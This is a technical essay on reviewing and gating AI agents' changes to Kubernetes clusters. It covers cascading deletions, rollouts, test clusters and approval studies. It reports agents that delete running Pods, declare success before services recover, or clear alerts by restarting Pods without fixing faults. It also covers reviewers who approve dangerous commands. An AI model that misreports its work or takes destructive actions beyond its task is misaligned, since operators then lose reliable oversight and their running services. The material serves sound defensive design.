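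Owner references can also cause a newly created object to be deleted. A namespaced owner must be in the same namespace as its dependent. If the agent tries to preserve an object from `shop-old` by copying its full YAML into `shop`, the copy may still refer to an owner in `shop-old`. Kubernetes treats that owner as absent, and the garbage collector may delete the copy. A dry run of the create request wouldn't show this. Kubernetes reports the problem afterwards in a warning event with the reason `OwnerRefInvalidNamespace`.

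### Finalizers

Deletion has two phases, finalization and removal. When the API server accepts a delete request for an object with finalizers, it sets `deletionTimestamp` and keeps the object. Each finalizer marks cleanup that a controller has to do, such as deleting a cloud load balancer. Each controller removes its own marker when it finishes. Kubernetes doesn't enforce an order because controllers could otherwise block each other forever. When the last marker is gone, the API server removes the object from etcd.

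Nobody can cancel a deletion once Kubernetes has set the object's `deletionTimestamp`. An object that still appears in `kubectl get` may therefore already be marked for deletion and waiting only for cleanup to finish.

An agent that finds an object stuck in this state may propose a patch that empties `metadata.finalizers`. Online advice often suggests this fix, and the diff is only a few removed lines. On an object with a `deletionTimestamp`, the patch completes the deletion and skips the cleanup, so a cloud load balancer or disk could remain with no record in the cluster. A gate should review such a patch as a deletion, even though RBAC and admission treat it as an update.

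### Namespaces

When someone deletes a namespace, the namespace controller gets a list from the API server of every kind of object that can exist in a namespace. It then deletes all objects of those kinds in the deleted namespace, including custom resources, according to the Kubernetes guide to custom resources. The controller doesn't rely on owner references, so `--cascade=orphan` would not protect the contents of `shop-old`.

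2i2c's *Incident report August 12 2025* (2025) shows how quickly deleting a namespace can stop an application. 2i2c runs online computing environments for researchers. One of its engineers accidentally deleted the `prod` namespace of the LEAP deployment while working on a different environment. All the Pods in the namespace stopped, and users had no access for about an hour. The engineer noticed the mistake before monitoring detected it, and 2i2c lost no data. Before redeploying, the team had to remove one last user's Pod so that the deletion could finish.

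The contents can also remain for days after the command runs. In *How the OOM Killer Deleted My Namespace, and Other Kubernetes Tales*, Bernaille describes how engineers at the monitoring company Datadog moved a Namespace manifest out of a Helm chart, a package of templates for an application. The next deployment deleted the namespace, but its contents disappeared four days later. The metrics API was unavailable, so the namespace controller couldn't list all the kinds in the API, and at that time an incomplete list stopped it from deleting anything. Since Kubernetes 1.14, it deletes as much as it can. If part of the cleanup is waiting, a check shortly after a deletion can still show resources that will be removed later.

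### Custom resource definitions

Deleting a CRD removes every custom resource of that kind, in every namespace. pkg.go.dev's *finalizer* (2025), the reference page for the code that does this, describes a controller that finalizes a CRD "by deleting all the CRs associated with it". The deletion can also remove other objects, because a custom resource often represents a whole system. If a CRD defines database clusters, each custom resource may own the Pods and storage of one database, so deleting the CRD could take down all the databases.

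An agent might propose this as a clean reinstallation of a broken operator. The preview would again be one line, but `kubectl get <custom-resource-name> -A` lists the objects that would be deleted across all namespaces.

Broadcom's *Deleting all CRDs from the Management and Workload clusters*, a support article for its telecoms software, describes the worst case, in which someone accidentally deleted every CRD in a cluster and had no etcd backup. Broadcom said recovery wasn't possible and the customer would have to redeploy all clusters and applications. Reinstalling a CRD restores the resource type but not its objects.

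A faulty CRD can also hold up other deletions. Red Hat recorded a case on OpenShift 4.9 in which Pods remained after `helm delete` and a namespace stayed in `Terminating`. The logs pointed to an invalid certificate in a CRD for machine-learning services, and deletions worked again once that CRD was removed. Gardener, a project for managing Kubernetes clusters, describes a similar failure. The garbage collector has to list every object to work out what depends on what, and it eventually stops if the webhook that converts some custom resources between versions is unreachable. Fixing such a fault could allow deletions requested days earlier to go ahead.

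### Volume claims and StatefulSets

Kubernetes binds each PersistentVolumeClaim to a PersistentVolume, the object that represents the disk. The volume's reclaim policy determines what happens after someone deletes the claim. Under `Delete`, the storage driver deletes the disk and its data, while `Retain` keeps both the volume object and the disk. Volumes that Kubernetes creates on demand get `Delete` unless the storage class specifies otherwise.

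A StatefulSet runs Pods that each keep their own storage, as databases usually need, and creates a claim for every Pod. Kubernetes' *KEP-1847*, the proposal for deleting these claims automatically, made that behavior optional because data often has to outlive the Pods. The setting has two parts, `whenDeleted` and `whenScaled`, and both default to keeping the claims. For a StatefulSet with three replicas and volumes with the policy `Delete`, the outcomes differ widely:

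| Change | Claims deleted | Disks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the StatefulSet, default settings | 0 | 0 |
| Delete the StatefulSet, `whenDeleted: Delete` | 3 | 3 |
| Scale from 3 replicas to 1, default settings | 0 | 0 |
| Scale from 3 replicas to 1, `whenScaled: Delete` | 2 | 2 |
| Delete the namespace, any settings | 3 | 3 |

The diff in the fourth row contains one changed number. A reviewer could not tell the third and fourth rows apart without checking the StatefulSet's retention setting.

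Two large outages show why `Retain` matters. InfluxData's *Deleting Production in a Few Easy Steps (and How to Fix It)* describes how a pull request gave a new Argo CD application the name of an existing one. Reviewers missed the difference between `app01` and `app02`, and Argo CD deleted an entire production environment of the company's database service. The main data survived because its volumes used the `Retain` policy. One component lost its volumes, which the team restored from an hourly backup. Full recovery took just under six hours.

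*When One Line Took Thousands of Websites Offline* (Barros and Henschel, 2023) describes how a faulty deployment tool at the physics laboratory CERN connected a controller that could delete projects to the wrong environment. The change went out at 14:44, and the first alerts came six minutes later. CERN reset the cluster's configuration at 15:23, but that could not bring back deleted objects, and the team understood the full scale only at 16:40. The main website returned at 21:00, and the cluster's resources were fully restored at 16:00 the next day. The engineers restored the objects from backup and removed the old claims' identifiers from the retained volumes to reattach them.

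A team can switch a volume to `Retain` before it deletes anything:

```
kubectl patch pv pvc-07c1 \
  -p '{"spec":{"persistentVolumeReclaimPolicy":"Retain"}}'
```

The disk then continues to cost money until someone deletes it by hand.

### Pruning and forced replacement

Pruning deletes objects without a delete command, and both kubectl and GitOps controllers can do it. `kubectl diff --prune` doesn't show the other objects that pruned objects contain or own. Pruning a namespace, for example, also deletes its contents.

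A mass deletion took down the travel site Skyscanner on August 24, 2021. According to iximiuz Labs' *Incident replay*, an exercise based on Skyscanner's account, an edit to a central configuration file dropped the `{{ }}` delimiters from a template, which then produced no valid namespaces or services. Argo CD treated that as the desired state and deleted 478 services across all regions. The site and its apps were down for four and a half hours, and full recovery took two more days. k8s.af's *Kubernetes Failure Stories*, a list of published outages, also lists namespace deletion as a factor.

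The exercise has the student add a check that counts the generated objects before the apply and stops if there are too few. In Argo CD, setting `allowEmpty: false` prevents syncing an application with no objects. Neither check would reliably catch a single missing Namespace manifest, as in the Datadog case. A gate can catch this more reliably by comparing object names before and after the change, treating each missing name as a delete command, and listing everything that command would remove.

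Argo CD can also exempt individual objects from pruning through the annotation `Prune=false`. After its outage, InfluxData added the annotation to objects that hold data and to their namespaces. If only a database's StatefulSet had the annotation, Argo CD could still delete its namespace, and the StatefulSet with it.

An agent whose apply fails on an immutable field may propose `kubectl replace --force`, which deletes the object and creates it again from the file. Replacing a Deployment this way normally stops all its Pods before new ones start. Replacing a volume claim whose volume has the reclaim policy `Delete` gives the application an empty disk under the old name, and replacing a namespace leaves it empty. If a policy rejects the new object after kubectl has deleted the old one, nothing replaces it. The reviewer therefore needs the same inventory as for a plain deletion, plus a separate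 preview of the new object.

### The inventory of `shop-old`

Read-only commands can list what the deletion would remove. `kubectl get all` is the obvious choice and a bad one, because it omits volume claims, ConfigMaps, Secrets and many custom resources. This command asks for every namespaced kind that the API server can list:

```bash
kubectl api-resources --verbs=list --namespaced -o name |
  xargs -n 1 kubectl get -n shop-old --ignore-not-found --no-headers \
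  -o custom-columns='K:.kind,N:.metadata.name,O:.metadata.ownerReferences[*].name,F:.metadata.finalizers[*]'
```

The four columns contain the kind, name, owner and finalizers. A few lines of the result might look like this:

```
Deployment              web                <none>       <none>
ReplicaSet              web-5d9c7b         web          <none>
Pod                     web-5d9c7b-k2x4p   web-5d9c7b   <none>
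StatefulSet             orders-db          <none>       <none>
Pod                     orders-db-0        orders-db    <none>
PersistentVolumeClaim   data-orders-db-0   <none>       kubernetes.io/pvc-protection
```

The PersistentVolumeClaim has no owner, so deleting only the StatefulSet `orders-db` would leave it in place. Its finalizer delays removal while a Pod is using the claim, but deleting the namespace also deletes the Pods, so the claim would then be removed too.

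Volumes don't belong to a namespace and need their own query:

```bash
kubectl get pv -o custom-columns='VOLUME:.metadata.name,NS:.spec.claimRef.namespace,CLAIM:.spec.claimRef.name,POLICY:.spec.persistentVolumeReclaimPolicy' |
  awk 'NR == 1 || $2 == "shop-old"'
```

```
VOLUME     NS         CLAIM              POLICY
pvc-07c1   shop-old   data-orders-db-0   Delete
pvc-3be9   shop-old   data-orders-db-1   Delete
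pvc-91fa   shop-old   data-orders-db-2   Delete
```

Set against the one-line preview, the main part of the inventory is:

| In `shop-old` | Number | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 3 | Gone, but easy to recreate if someone has the manifests |
| StatefulSet | 1 | Gone, with the same condition |
| Pods | 9 (two per Deployment, three for the StatefulSet) | Stopped |
| Volume claims | 3 | Gone |
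| Disks | 3 | Deleted with their data, recoverable only from a backup |

Backups can be in the same namespace. A VolumeSnapshot, which represents a copy of a disk, is namespaced, and its deletion policy determines whether deleting it also deletes the stored copy.

To delete a single object instead of a namespace, the gate has to follow the owner references down. The API has no query for an object's dependents, so the script reads all the candidates and compares UIDs:

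```bash
owner=$(kubectl get deployment web -n shop-old -o jsonpath='{.metadata.uid}')
kubectl get replicasets -n shop-old -o json | jq -r --arg owner "$owner" \
  '.items[] | select(any(.metadata.ownerReferences[]?; .uid == $owner))
   | .metadata.name'
```

Repeating the search with each ReplicaSet's UID finds the Pods. If the owner is cluster-scoped, its dependents can be in any namespace, so the search has to cover every namespace.

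These queries need broad read access, including `list` on Secrets, which exposes their values, so the account that runs them should belong to the gate, not the agent. If one kind fails to list, the first command prints an error and continues, and the inventory looks complete even though that kind is missing. The gate should catch the error, report the inventory as incomplete and name the missing kind.

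### What the inventory misses

Deleting a custom resource can also remove resources outside the cluster. GoLinuxCloud's *Kubernetes Finalizers* describes a custom resource with a storage bucket, a domain name record and an external database. The garbage collector can't delete those, so the operator adds a finalizer and cleans them up itself. The inventory shows only the finalizer's name, so a reviewer has to look up what the operator deletes, and whether it deletes the external database or only disconnects it. In the CERN outage, the websites' databases were outside the cluster, and the team had to ask the database group for help.

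**Users in other namespaces.** `checkout` might still read old orders from `orders-db`. Services have network names that include their namespace, so a text search can find some of these connections:

```bash
kubectl get deployments,statefulsets,cronjobs,configmaps -A -o yaml |
  grep -nF '.shop-old'
```

The search misses addresses in Secrets or in the program's code, and anything outside the cluster that connects to the namespace.

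An admission webhook's configuration is cluster-wide, but the program behind it runs in a namespace. If someone deletes that namespace before the configuration, the API server keeps calling a webhook that no longer exists. In *How to delete a resource with the error*, Meunier (2024) describes accidentally deleting the namespace of a GitLab test installation before uninstalling its Helm release, then getting the error `failed calling webhook` when he tried to clean up. To check the namespace `shop-old`, the gate can look for that name in the `clientConfig` of every webhook configuration.

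No query can show that nobody needs the data. Barros and Henschel recommend turning something off and waiting one week to three months before deleting it. For `shop-old`, the team would record the replica counts, scale the Deployments and the StatefulSet to zero, and see whether anyone complains. If someone does, restoring the old counts brings the applications back, as long as the StatefulSet doesn't delete its claims when it scales down.

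### Who sends the later deletes

The operators might have a policy that `ops-agent` may not delete volume claims. It would not stop the loss of the three disks, because the agent never sends a request to delete a claim:

| Step | Sender | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `ops-agent`, or the account that applies its proposal | Deletes the namespace `shop-old` |
| 2 | Namespace controller | Deletes the claims and everything else in the namespace |
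| 3 | Garbage collector | Deletes any dependents that remain |
| 4 | Storage driver | Deletes the three disks, outside the Kubernetes API |

On most clusters, the controllers in steps 2 and 3 use their own service accounts, `namespace-controller` and `generic-garbage-collector` in the namespace `kube-system`. RBAC has the same gap, because an account with `delete` on namespaces can destroy every claim in them without any permission on claims. The audit log would also attribute those deletes to the controller, so an investigator would have to trace them back to the namespace deletion.

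An admission rule against deleting custom resources might not apply when someone deletes their CRD, because the controller that then deletes the resources is part of the API server's code and works through its storage interfaces (pkg.go.dev). It is safer to protect the CRD itself.

A rule that blocks everyone from deleting claims also stops the namespace controller, but only after it has deleted other objects. The earlier policy on the label `holds-data` would do this if someone had labeled the claims but not the namespace. The API server would accept the deletion of `shop-old`, and the controller would remove the Deployments and Pods and then fail to delete the claims. *Kubernetes namespace stuck in Terminating*, a troubleshooting guide, explains that the namespace has its own finalizer, which the controller clears only after every object inside is gone. So `shop-old` would stay in `Terminating`,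 with its applications stopped and its disks intact, and the API server would refuse to create anything new there. The operators could then set the volumes to `Retain`, lift the rule and let the deletion finish.

Leftover webhooks can block deletions by accident. Red Hat describes an operator for build pipelines that left its webhooks registered after someone uninstalled it. Because no program remained to handle their requests, nobody could delete the operator's remaining custom resources.

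A rule is better placed on the object that the agent addresses. OpenKruise, a Kubernetes extension, includes deletion protection that Alibaba Cloud developed for its own clusters after cascading deletions caused failures. Operators enable the feature and put the label `policy.kruise.io/delete-protection` on an object. The value `Always` blocks every deletion until someone removes the label. With `Cascading`, a namespace can be deleted only if it has no active Pods, a CRD only if it has no custom resources, and a Deployment only if it has no replicas, according to OpenKruise's *Deletion Protection*. Tencent Cloud offers similar rules for namespaces and CRDs on its managed clusters, but they default to dry-run mode, so operators have to switch them to blocking.

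`Cascading` would block the deletion of `shop-old` while its nine Pods are running. It would allow the deletion once an agent or an engineer had scaled everything to zero, even though the three claims and their disks would still exist. A namespace that holds data needs `Always`, or a rule that checks for claims as well as Pods.

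## Anticipating what controllers will do after the change is stored

Even if a dry run correctly predicts every field of the new `checkout` object, applying the change can still stop payments. Controllers, the scheduler and the nodes (the machines that run the Pods) act only on stored objects, so a dry run doesn't trigger them, and the API can't preview what they would do. Whoever reviews the change has to predict that from the rules each controller follows and the state of the cluster.

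### The rollout of `checkout`

According to Kubernetes' *Deployments*, a rollout starts if and only if the Pod template changes. The agent's edit changes three fields there, so the Deployment controller replaces all six Pods. By default it does this gradually, within two limits of 25 percent. Kubernetes' *Update a Deployment Without Downtime* explains how the percentages become whole Pods:

- `maxUnavailable` rounds down. A quarter of 6 is 1.5, so 1 Pod may be missing and at least 5 must stay available.
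- `maxSurge` rounds up. The same 1.5 becomes 2, so at most 8 Pods may exist.

Suppose that no node has 3Gi of memory left to reserve. The rollout then gets this far:

| Step | Old Pods | New Pods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| The controller adds two new Pods | 6 | 2, waiting | 8 |
| It removes one old Pod | 5 | 2, waiting | 7 |
| It adds another new Pod | 5 | 3, waiting | 8 |

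The controller can't add a Pod because 8 already exist, and it can't remove one because only 5 are available. The three new Pods wait for memory while the five old ones keep serving. The old Pods also keep crashing, because they still have the old settings and the availability limit only restricts removals by the controller. After 600 seconds without progress, Kubernetes sets the Deployment's `Progressing` condition to `False`, but it doesn't undo the change. An agent that stopped when `kubectl apply` reported success, ten minutes earlier, would have told the engineer that the crashes were fixed.

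A Deployment can also use the strategy `Recreate`, which terminates all old Pods before adding any new ones. Blue Matador, a software company, recommends it for programs that must never run twice at once. Under `Recreate`, all six Pods of `checkout` would stop, the six new ones would wait for memory, and the shop would take no payments until someone intervened. The diff would be the same in both cases, because the agent leaves the strategy alone and `kubectl diff` omits most unchanged fields. The gate can print the strategy separately:

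```
kubectl get deployment checkout -n shop -o jsonpath='{.spec.strategy}'
```

If the `checkout` Pods have a higher priority than other Pods in the cluster, they may not have to wait, because the scheduler can evict lower-priority Pods to make room. A change to payments could therefore stop the shop's search service, which does not appear in the preview.

The agent's other two edits can also stall the rollout. If the image tag 2.5.0 doesn't exist, the nodes can't download the image. If the program exits at startup without `PAYMENT_TIMEOUT`, the new Pods crash. In both cases, the limits keep most of the old Pods running.

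A program that starts without the variable and then mishandles payments would do more damage. Kubernetes treats a Pod as ready once it passes its readiness probe, a check that the team defines. If there is no probe, the Pod counts as ready once its containers are running. If the probe tests only whether the web server responds, it would pass even while every payment failed, and the controller would replace all six Pods.

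Some edits have a delayed effect. Changing a ConfigMap doesn't start a rollout, and Pods that read it through environment variables keep the old values until they restart. If the new values are wrong, the fault might not appear until a node fails a week later, when nobody connects it with the agent's edit.

### Labels, selectors and network policies

A Service sends traffic to the Pods whose labels match its selector. Suppose the Service for `checkout` selects `app: checkout` and `tier: payments`, while the Deployment's selector requires only `app: checkout`. If an agent removes the `tier` label from the Pod template, the diff shows one removed line, the API server accepts the edit, and the rollout finishes with six healthy Pods. None of them has the label, so the Service has no Pods to send traffic to once the last old Pod is gone. An edit to the Service's selector can cut off traffic within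 seconds because it takes effect without a rollout.

To add a label to a Deployment's immutable selector, an agent may propose deleting the Deployment with `--cascade=orphan`, which keeps the old Pods running, and then recreating it. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the new Deployment won't recognize Pods that lack the added label. The old Pods then keep running alongside the new ones, and a Service that matches both splits its traffic between two versions of the program.

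A NetworkPolicy restricts which connections a Pod may accept or open. The cluster's network plugin enforces it, and if the plugin doesn't support network policies, the stored object has no effect. If the plugin does support them, a Pod accepts all incoming traffic until a policy for incoming traffic selects it, then accepts only what its policies allow. An agent that adds a policy allowing the front end to reach `checkout` could therefore cut off every other caller, even though the diff would show only added lines that appear to grant access.

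A change can also affect programs that it doesn't modify. In the cluster that Billey deliberately broke, one fault scaled `redis-cart`, which stores shopping carts, to zero replicas. The whole demonstration shop then returned HTTP 500 errors.

### Autoscalers and GitOps controllers that overwrite changes

If an agent scales `checkout` to 10 replicas but the load requires only 6, a HorizontalPodAutoscaler, the Kubernetes autoscaler for replica counts, sets the count back to 6. But if the agent sets the count to zero, the autoscaler normally pauses and the application stays off.

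Raising the memory request can itself change the number of replicas. The autoscaler can measure memory use as a percentage of the request, and it calculates:

```
desired replicas = current replicas × current use ÷ target use, rounded up
```

Suppose the target is 90 percent and each Pod uses 0.9Gi on average. With a request of 1Gi, the autoscaler calculates that it needs 6 × 90 ÷ 90 = 6 Pods. With a request of 3Gi, the same usage is only 30 percent of the request, so it calculates 6 × 30 ÷ 90 = 2 Pods. If the rollout succeeds, the autoscaler would scale payments from six Pods to two after its default wait of five minutes, unless its configured minimum is higher. Each remaining Pod would handle three times the traffic. A policy against large replica cuts wouldn't prevent this if the operators had exempted the autoscaler.

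A VerticalPodAutoscaler adjusts memory requests instead of replica counts. It can replace the agent's 3Gi request with its own value when Kubernetes creates the Pods, so a dry run of the Deployment won't show the replacement.

GitOps controllers can undo a change made directly to the cluster. If Argo CD manages `checkout` with self-healing turned on, it detects that the live Deployment differs from the repository and restores the old manifest. That starts a second rollout, and the crashes return. An agent that watches for crashes may then reapply its fix, and the two could keep reversing each other's changes, replacing Pods each time. Without self-healing, the fix lasts until the next synchronization, which may happen when a colleague merges an unrelated change. Making the change in Git avoids both problems.

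### Operators that rebuild what they manage

A single field in a custom resource can control a whole database. Suppose an agent changes `storageClass: standard` to `storageClass: fast` in an object that describes a database cluster. The API server checks the value against the schema and policies, and the diff shows one line removed and one added. The operator's code determines what happens next. One operator might apply the new class only to disks it creates later. Another might delete each database Pod and its disk in turn, then rebuild that copy from the remaining ones. If the database has only one copy, this would delete it with no other copy to rebuild from.

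A reviewer can't tell from the object which of these cases applies, and the behavior can change between operator versions. They need to check the documentation for the installed version or test the change on a disposable database. The gate can at least flag every custom resource whose operator manages storage and send it to a person.

### Tests that measure what agents' changes do

Valid YAML doesn't guarantee that a system will work, and several research groups now grade agents on how the running system behaves after a change. *NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) includes one such test, built from a demonstration shop with 11 services and 13 network policies on a small local cluster. The test breaks the policies in five ways, used alone or in pairs, such as removing a rule for incoming traffic, changing port 9555 to 8080 or changing the protocol from TCP to UDP. The agent receives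 a list of connections that don't match the intended ones and issues one command at a time. The test rechecks the connections between Pods after each command, so it also catches repairs that break a working connection.

Zhou and colleagues tested five agents based on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. On average, the agents solved 24 percent of the tasks, which covered Kubernetes and two other kinds of network task. One agent deleted a running Pod, which immediately interrupted the service. Two of the agents had similar safety scores on 150 Kubernetes tasks, but one was noticeably less safe when tested on 2,000. The models are old, so the success rates are weak evidence of how current agents perform.

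*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 90 problems in live clusters. In one problem, a service lacks an environment variable it needs to send requests, much like the loss of `PAYMENT_TIMEOUT`. A repair counts only if the fault is gone and the system has recovered, measured partly by whether users' requests succeed. Success rates ranged from 40.4 to 78.5 percent. Even after a correct diagnosis, the repair worked only 68 to 89 percent of the time, so a convincing explanation from the agent doesn't guarantee that its change will work. Clark and colleagues also note that in an earlier benchmark, restarting Pods in a loop cleared the alert in 8 of 18 problems without fixing the defect. A gate that checks only whether the alert has stopped could approve a change that leaves the defect in place.

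Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, ran ten model configurations on 20 repair tasks, for 3,000 trials. They kept traffic running for three minutes after the agent finished and checked that the repair survived a restart or a repeat of the original trigger. The best configuration passed about 64 percent of its trials. In 1,638 trials the agent carried out every step of the reference solution, yet only 59 percent of those passed. Of the 672 that failed, about half did so because the agent declared success before the service had recovered. Most of the others failed a safety check, often because the agent made a further change that spoiled its repair. The tasks target known weaknesses of AI models, so these rates probably understate performance on routine maintenance.

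When many faults overlapped, agents sometimes did more harm than doing nothing. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) injected about 60 overlapping faults into a live cluster over an hour. Each fault disappeared by itself after four to twelve minutes, and no method repaired more than 2.4 percent of them before then. With Kimi K2.5, four methods increased degraded user traffic by 24 to 51 percent compared with a run without intervention, but the same four reduced it with GPT-5.6 Luna. Each figure averages runs on only three applications, and correct repairs received no credit if they came after the fault had disappeared.

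These experiments measure repairs, not previews, so they don't show how many bad changes a preview gate would have caught. But a harmful change that the API server accepted would normally have passed a dry run too.

### Capacity and dependency queries

The stalled rollout of `checkout` is predictable from data the cluster already has. This command prints three memory figures for each node:

```
kubectl describe nodes | grep -E '^Name:|^  memory'
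```

Each node has a total amount of memory, a part of it that is available to Pods, and an amount that Pods have already reserved. Subtracting the reserved amount from the available part gives the space for new Pods. The gate has to check this space node by node, because a Pod can't be split between machines. At its peak, the rollout could have six new Pods and two old ones, which reserve 20Gi, or 14Gi more than today. Ten nodes with 1.5Gi free on each can't accept a single 3Gi Pod, even though they have 15Gi free in total. Removing an old Pod frees another 1Gi on its node, but the resulting 2.5Gi is still too little.

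The real peak can be higher because Kubernetes doesn't count Pods that are shutting down toward the limit of 8, and those Pods hold their memory until they exit. Placement rules can also keep `checkout` off a node that has enough free memory. But some clusters add nodes when Pods are waiting, and the new nodes may resolve a calculated shortage.

Other queries find the controllers and objects that affect `checkout`:

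| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Does an autoscaler set the replicas? | `kubectl get hpa -n shop` |
| Which Services select its Pods? | `kubectl get services -n shop -o wide` |
| Which network policies apply to it? | `kubectl get networkpolicies -n shop` |
| Does a GitOps controller manage it? | The Deployment's labels and annotations |
| Which programs have written to it? | `kubectl get deployment checkout -n shop -o yaml --show-managed-fields` |

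A gate can run these queries automatically and compare the selectors with the labels in the future Pod template. The queries find only relationships that Kubernetes records. For example, the link between Billey's shop and `redis-cart` depends on the program connecting to that address, and it need not appear in any selector or owner reference.

### Test clusters and simulated nodes

When the rules are too complicated to work through by hand, a team can apply the change somewhere else and watch. There are three common ways to do that:

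| Environment | What it runs | What it can't reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test cluster | The full system, including containers | Production's traffic, data and free memory |
| Virtual cluster | Its own API server and controllers, with Pods on another cluster's nodes | Production's traffic and data, and any operator or policy that nobody has installed in it |
| KWOK, a Kubernetes simulator | A real API server, controllers and scheduler, with nodes and Pods that exist only as records | Image downloads, crashes, memory use and network traffic |

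KWOK works well for the memory question. An engineer can create ten simulated nodes with 1.5Gi free, apply the manifest and see three Pods waiting. The result depends on how accurately the engineer copied the node sizes, existing Pods and placement rules. KWOK can't detect the loss of `PAYMENT_TIMEOUT`, because it doesn't run the containers.

A full test cluster doesn't have to be large. Fu and colleagues created a new one for every trial on a rented machine with 8 virtual processors and 32 GB of memory, and one of their applications had 47 Pods. A cluster that size is enough to find out whether the new `checkout` starts and whether its Service still reaches it. A virtual cluster also shows whether the Pods fit on real nodes, but if those nodes belong to production, the test Pods compete with customer workloads for memory.

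Load is harder to copy to a test cluster than objects. One problem in SREGym combines a 50-millisecond connection timeout with up to 30 retries. At 3,000 requests per second, a brief CPU strain makes every request time out and retry at once, and the overload continues after the strain passes. The same settings could look healthy on a quiet test cluster, so a team that changes timeouts needs to generate realistic traffic there. Zhou and colleagues caution that test environments still lack the gradual drift and hidden dependencies of real systems.

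### Staged rollout and automatic rollback

A staged rollout tests the change in production on a small share of the traffic. The team might run one Pod with the new manifest beside the six old ones, behind the same Service, so the new Pod receives about one payment in seven. Tools such as Argo Rollouts and Flagger can then compare error rates, increase the share step by step, and return the traffic to the old version if the new one does worse.

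An ordinary Deployment has no automatic rollback, but a short script can add a basic one:

```bash
kubectl apply -f checkout.yaml &&
  { kubectl rollout status deployment/checkout -n shop --timeout=15m ||
    kubectl rollout undo deployment/checkout -n shop; }
```

If the new Pods don't become available in time, the second command fails and the third restores the previous Pod template. This would end the stalled rollout caused by the memory shortage. The script wouldn't react to Pods that pass their readiness probe and then fail to process payments, so the gate also needs to measure the service itself, such as by the proportion of payments that succeed. Under `Recreate`, the old Pods would already be gone, and payments would be down for up to 15 minutes before the script reacted.

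The observation period has to be long enough for the fault to reappear. If `checkout` leaks memory at a steady rate, it takes about three times as long to fill 3Gi as 1Gi, so a container that used to crash after two hours would now last about six. A ten-minute check would pass despite the leak. Fu and colleagues found that in 782 of 1,948 failed trials, the change was in place when the agent finished but didn't survive a restart or the next trigger. For `checkout`, a useful trial would include a restart and the busiest hour of the day.

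`kubectl rollout undo` restores only the Pod template, so a changed replica count or ConfigMap stays changed. If version 2.5.0 has converted the payment records to a new format, the restored version 2.4.1 may be unable to read them. If the new manifest came from Git, a GitOps controller can reapply it after the rollback, so the team also has to revert the commit.

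## Choosing who reviews the output and what they see

The gate can collect a diff, policy results, a list of what the deletion would remove and an estimate of how the rollout will go, but someone still has to decide whether the agent's two changes should run. The best reviewer for the new `checkout` manifest may know nothing about `shop-old`. A reviewer who sees only the two commands can't judge either change.

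### What each reviewer can catch

The delays in this table are rough estimates, because they vary from team to team.

| Reviewer | Likely to catch | Likely to miss | Delay | Who answers for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who gave the task | Edits nobody asked for, such as the new image version | Details of a service they don't run | Minutes | That engineer, who also wants the task finished |
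| Service owner | That `checkout` needs `PAYMENT_TIMEOUT` | Effects on other teams' services | Hours, or days over a weekend | The team that runs the service |
| On-call engineer | Bad timing, such as an outage or full nodes | The purpose of individual settings | Minutes, day or night | The on-call engineer, often with little background |
| Fixed rule | Every breach of a condition that someone wrote down | Everything else | Seconds | Whoever approved the rule |
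| Second language model | A mismatch between the request and the diff | Facts missing from its input | Seconds to minutes | Nobody, unless the team names a person |

For `checkout`, the first two reviewers complement each other because one would question the new version and the other would question the lost variable. During an outage, the on-call engineer may have to decide alone and can ask for a manifest that changes only the memory request.

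The reviewer for `shop-old` should know whether anybody still uses the orders in its database, because a request to "tidy up" doesn't establish that. If the team can't find an owner for the namespace, it should wait to make the change.

The gate should require two separate approvals and record who approved what, because the cluster's audit log records only the account that applied the change. Many repositories stop authors from approving their own pull requests, but if the agent's account opened the pull request, the engineer who gave it the task may be able to approve it alone.

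### How carefully people review agents' requests

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the coding agent's permission prompts. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported an earlier Anthropic figure of 93 percent. These rates alone prove little, since most prompts probably concern harmless commands.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which one approval prompt, partway through a coding session, showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these prompts.

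People did much better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another had a model review the actions, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never". The standing rules blocked about 40 percent of the overreach, approving each action blocked 20 percentage points more, and model review blocked 14.5 points more than the rules.

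The two experiments differ in many ways, but one difference that matters for a gate is how often reviewers saw a bad prompt. More than a third of Yan's prompts should have been refused, while Anthropic's testers saw one bad prompt in a whole session. Reviewers who almost never find anything wrong may stop looking. The standing rules did worst mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of the overreach when prompted. A team that writes "ask a person" into every rule could have the same problem.

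Reviewers also need to see what a request would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents in which agents damaged files or could have done so, and finds that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other developers, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But developers who inspected diffs reported fewer careless approvals of destructive commands and of changes to infrastructure or production configuration. This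 may be because careful developers are also more likely to inspect diffs, so the survey can't establish that seeing a diff improves review. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help, since developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem with agents approved carelessly more often than the rest (70 percent against 43 percent).

Pull requests get some scrutiny too. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) finds that GitHub maintainers merged infrastructure changes from undisclosed AI agents 4 percentage points less often than changes from people in the same repository. Merge rates don't measure how many faults the reviewers caught.

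No published study appears to test how well people or models review Kubernetes diffs. Even the operations tools have little controlled evidence. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026) surveyed K8sGPT, HolmesGPT and Robusta in May 2026 and found no published comparison of any of them with the language model switched on and off. The paper's test framework includes an approver, but it is a program with an adjustable delay and refusal rate. It tests how an agent reacts to a refusal, so it doesn't measure how well a reviewer judges a diff.

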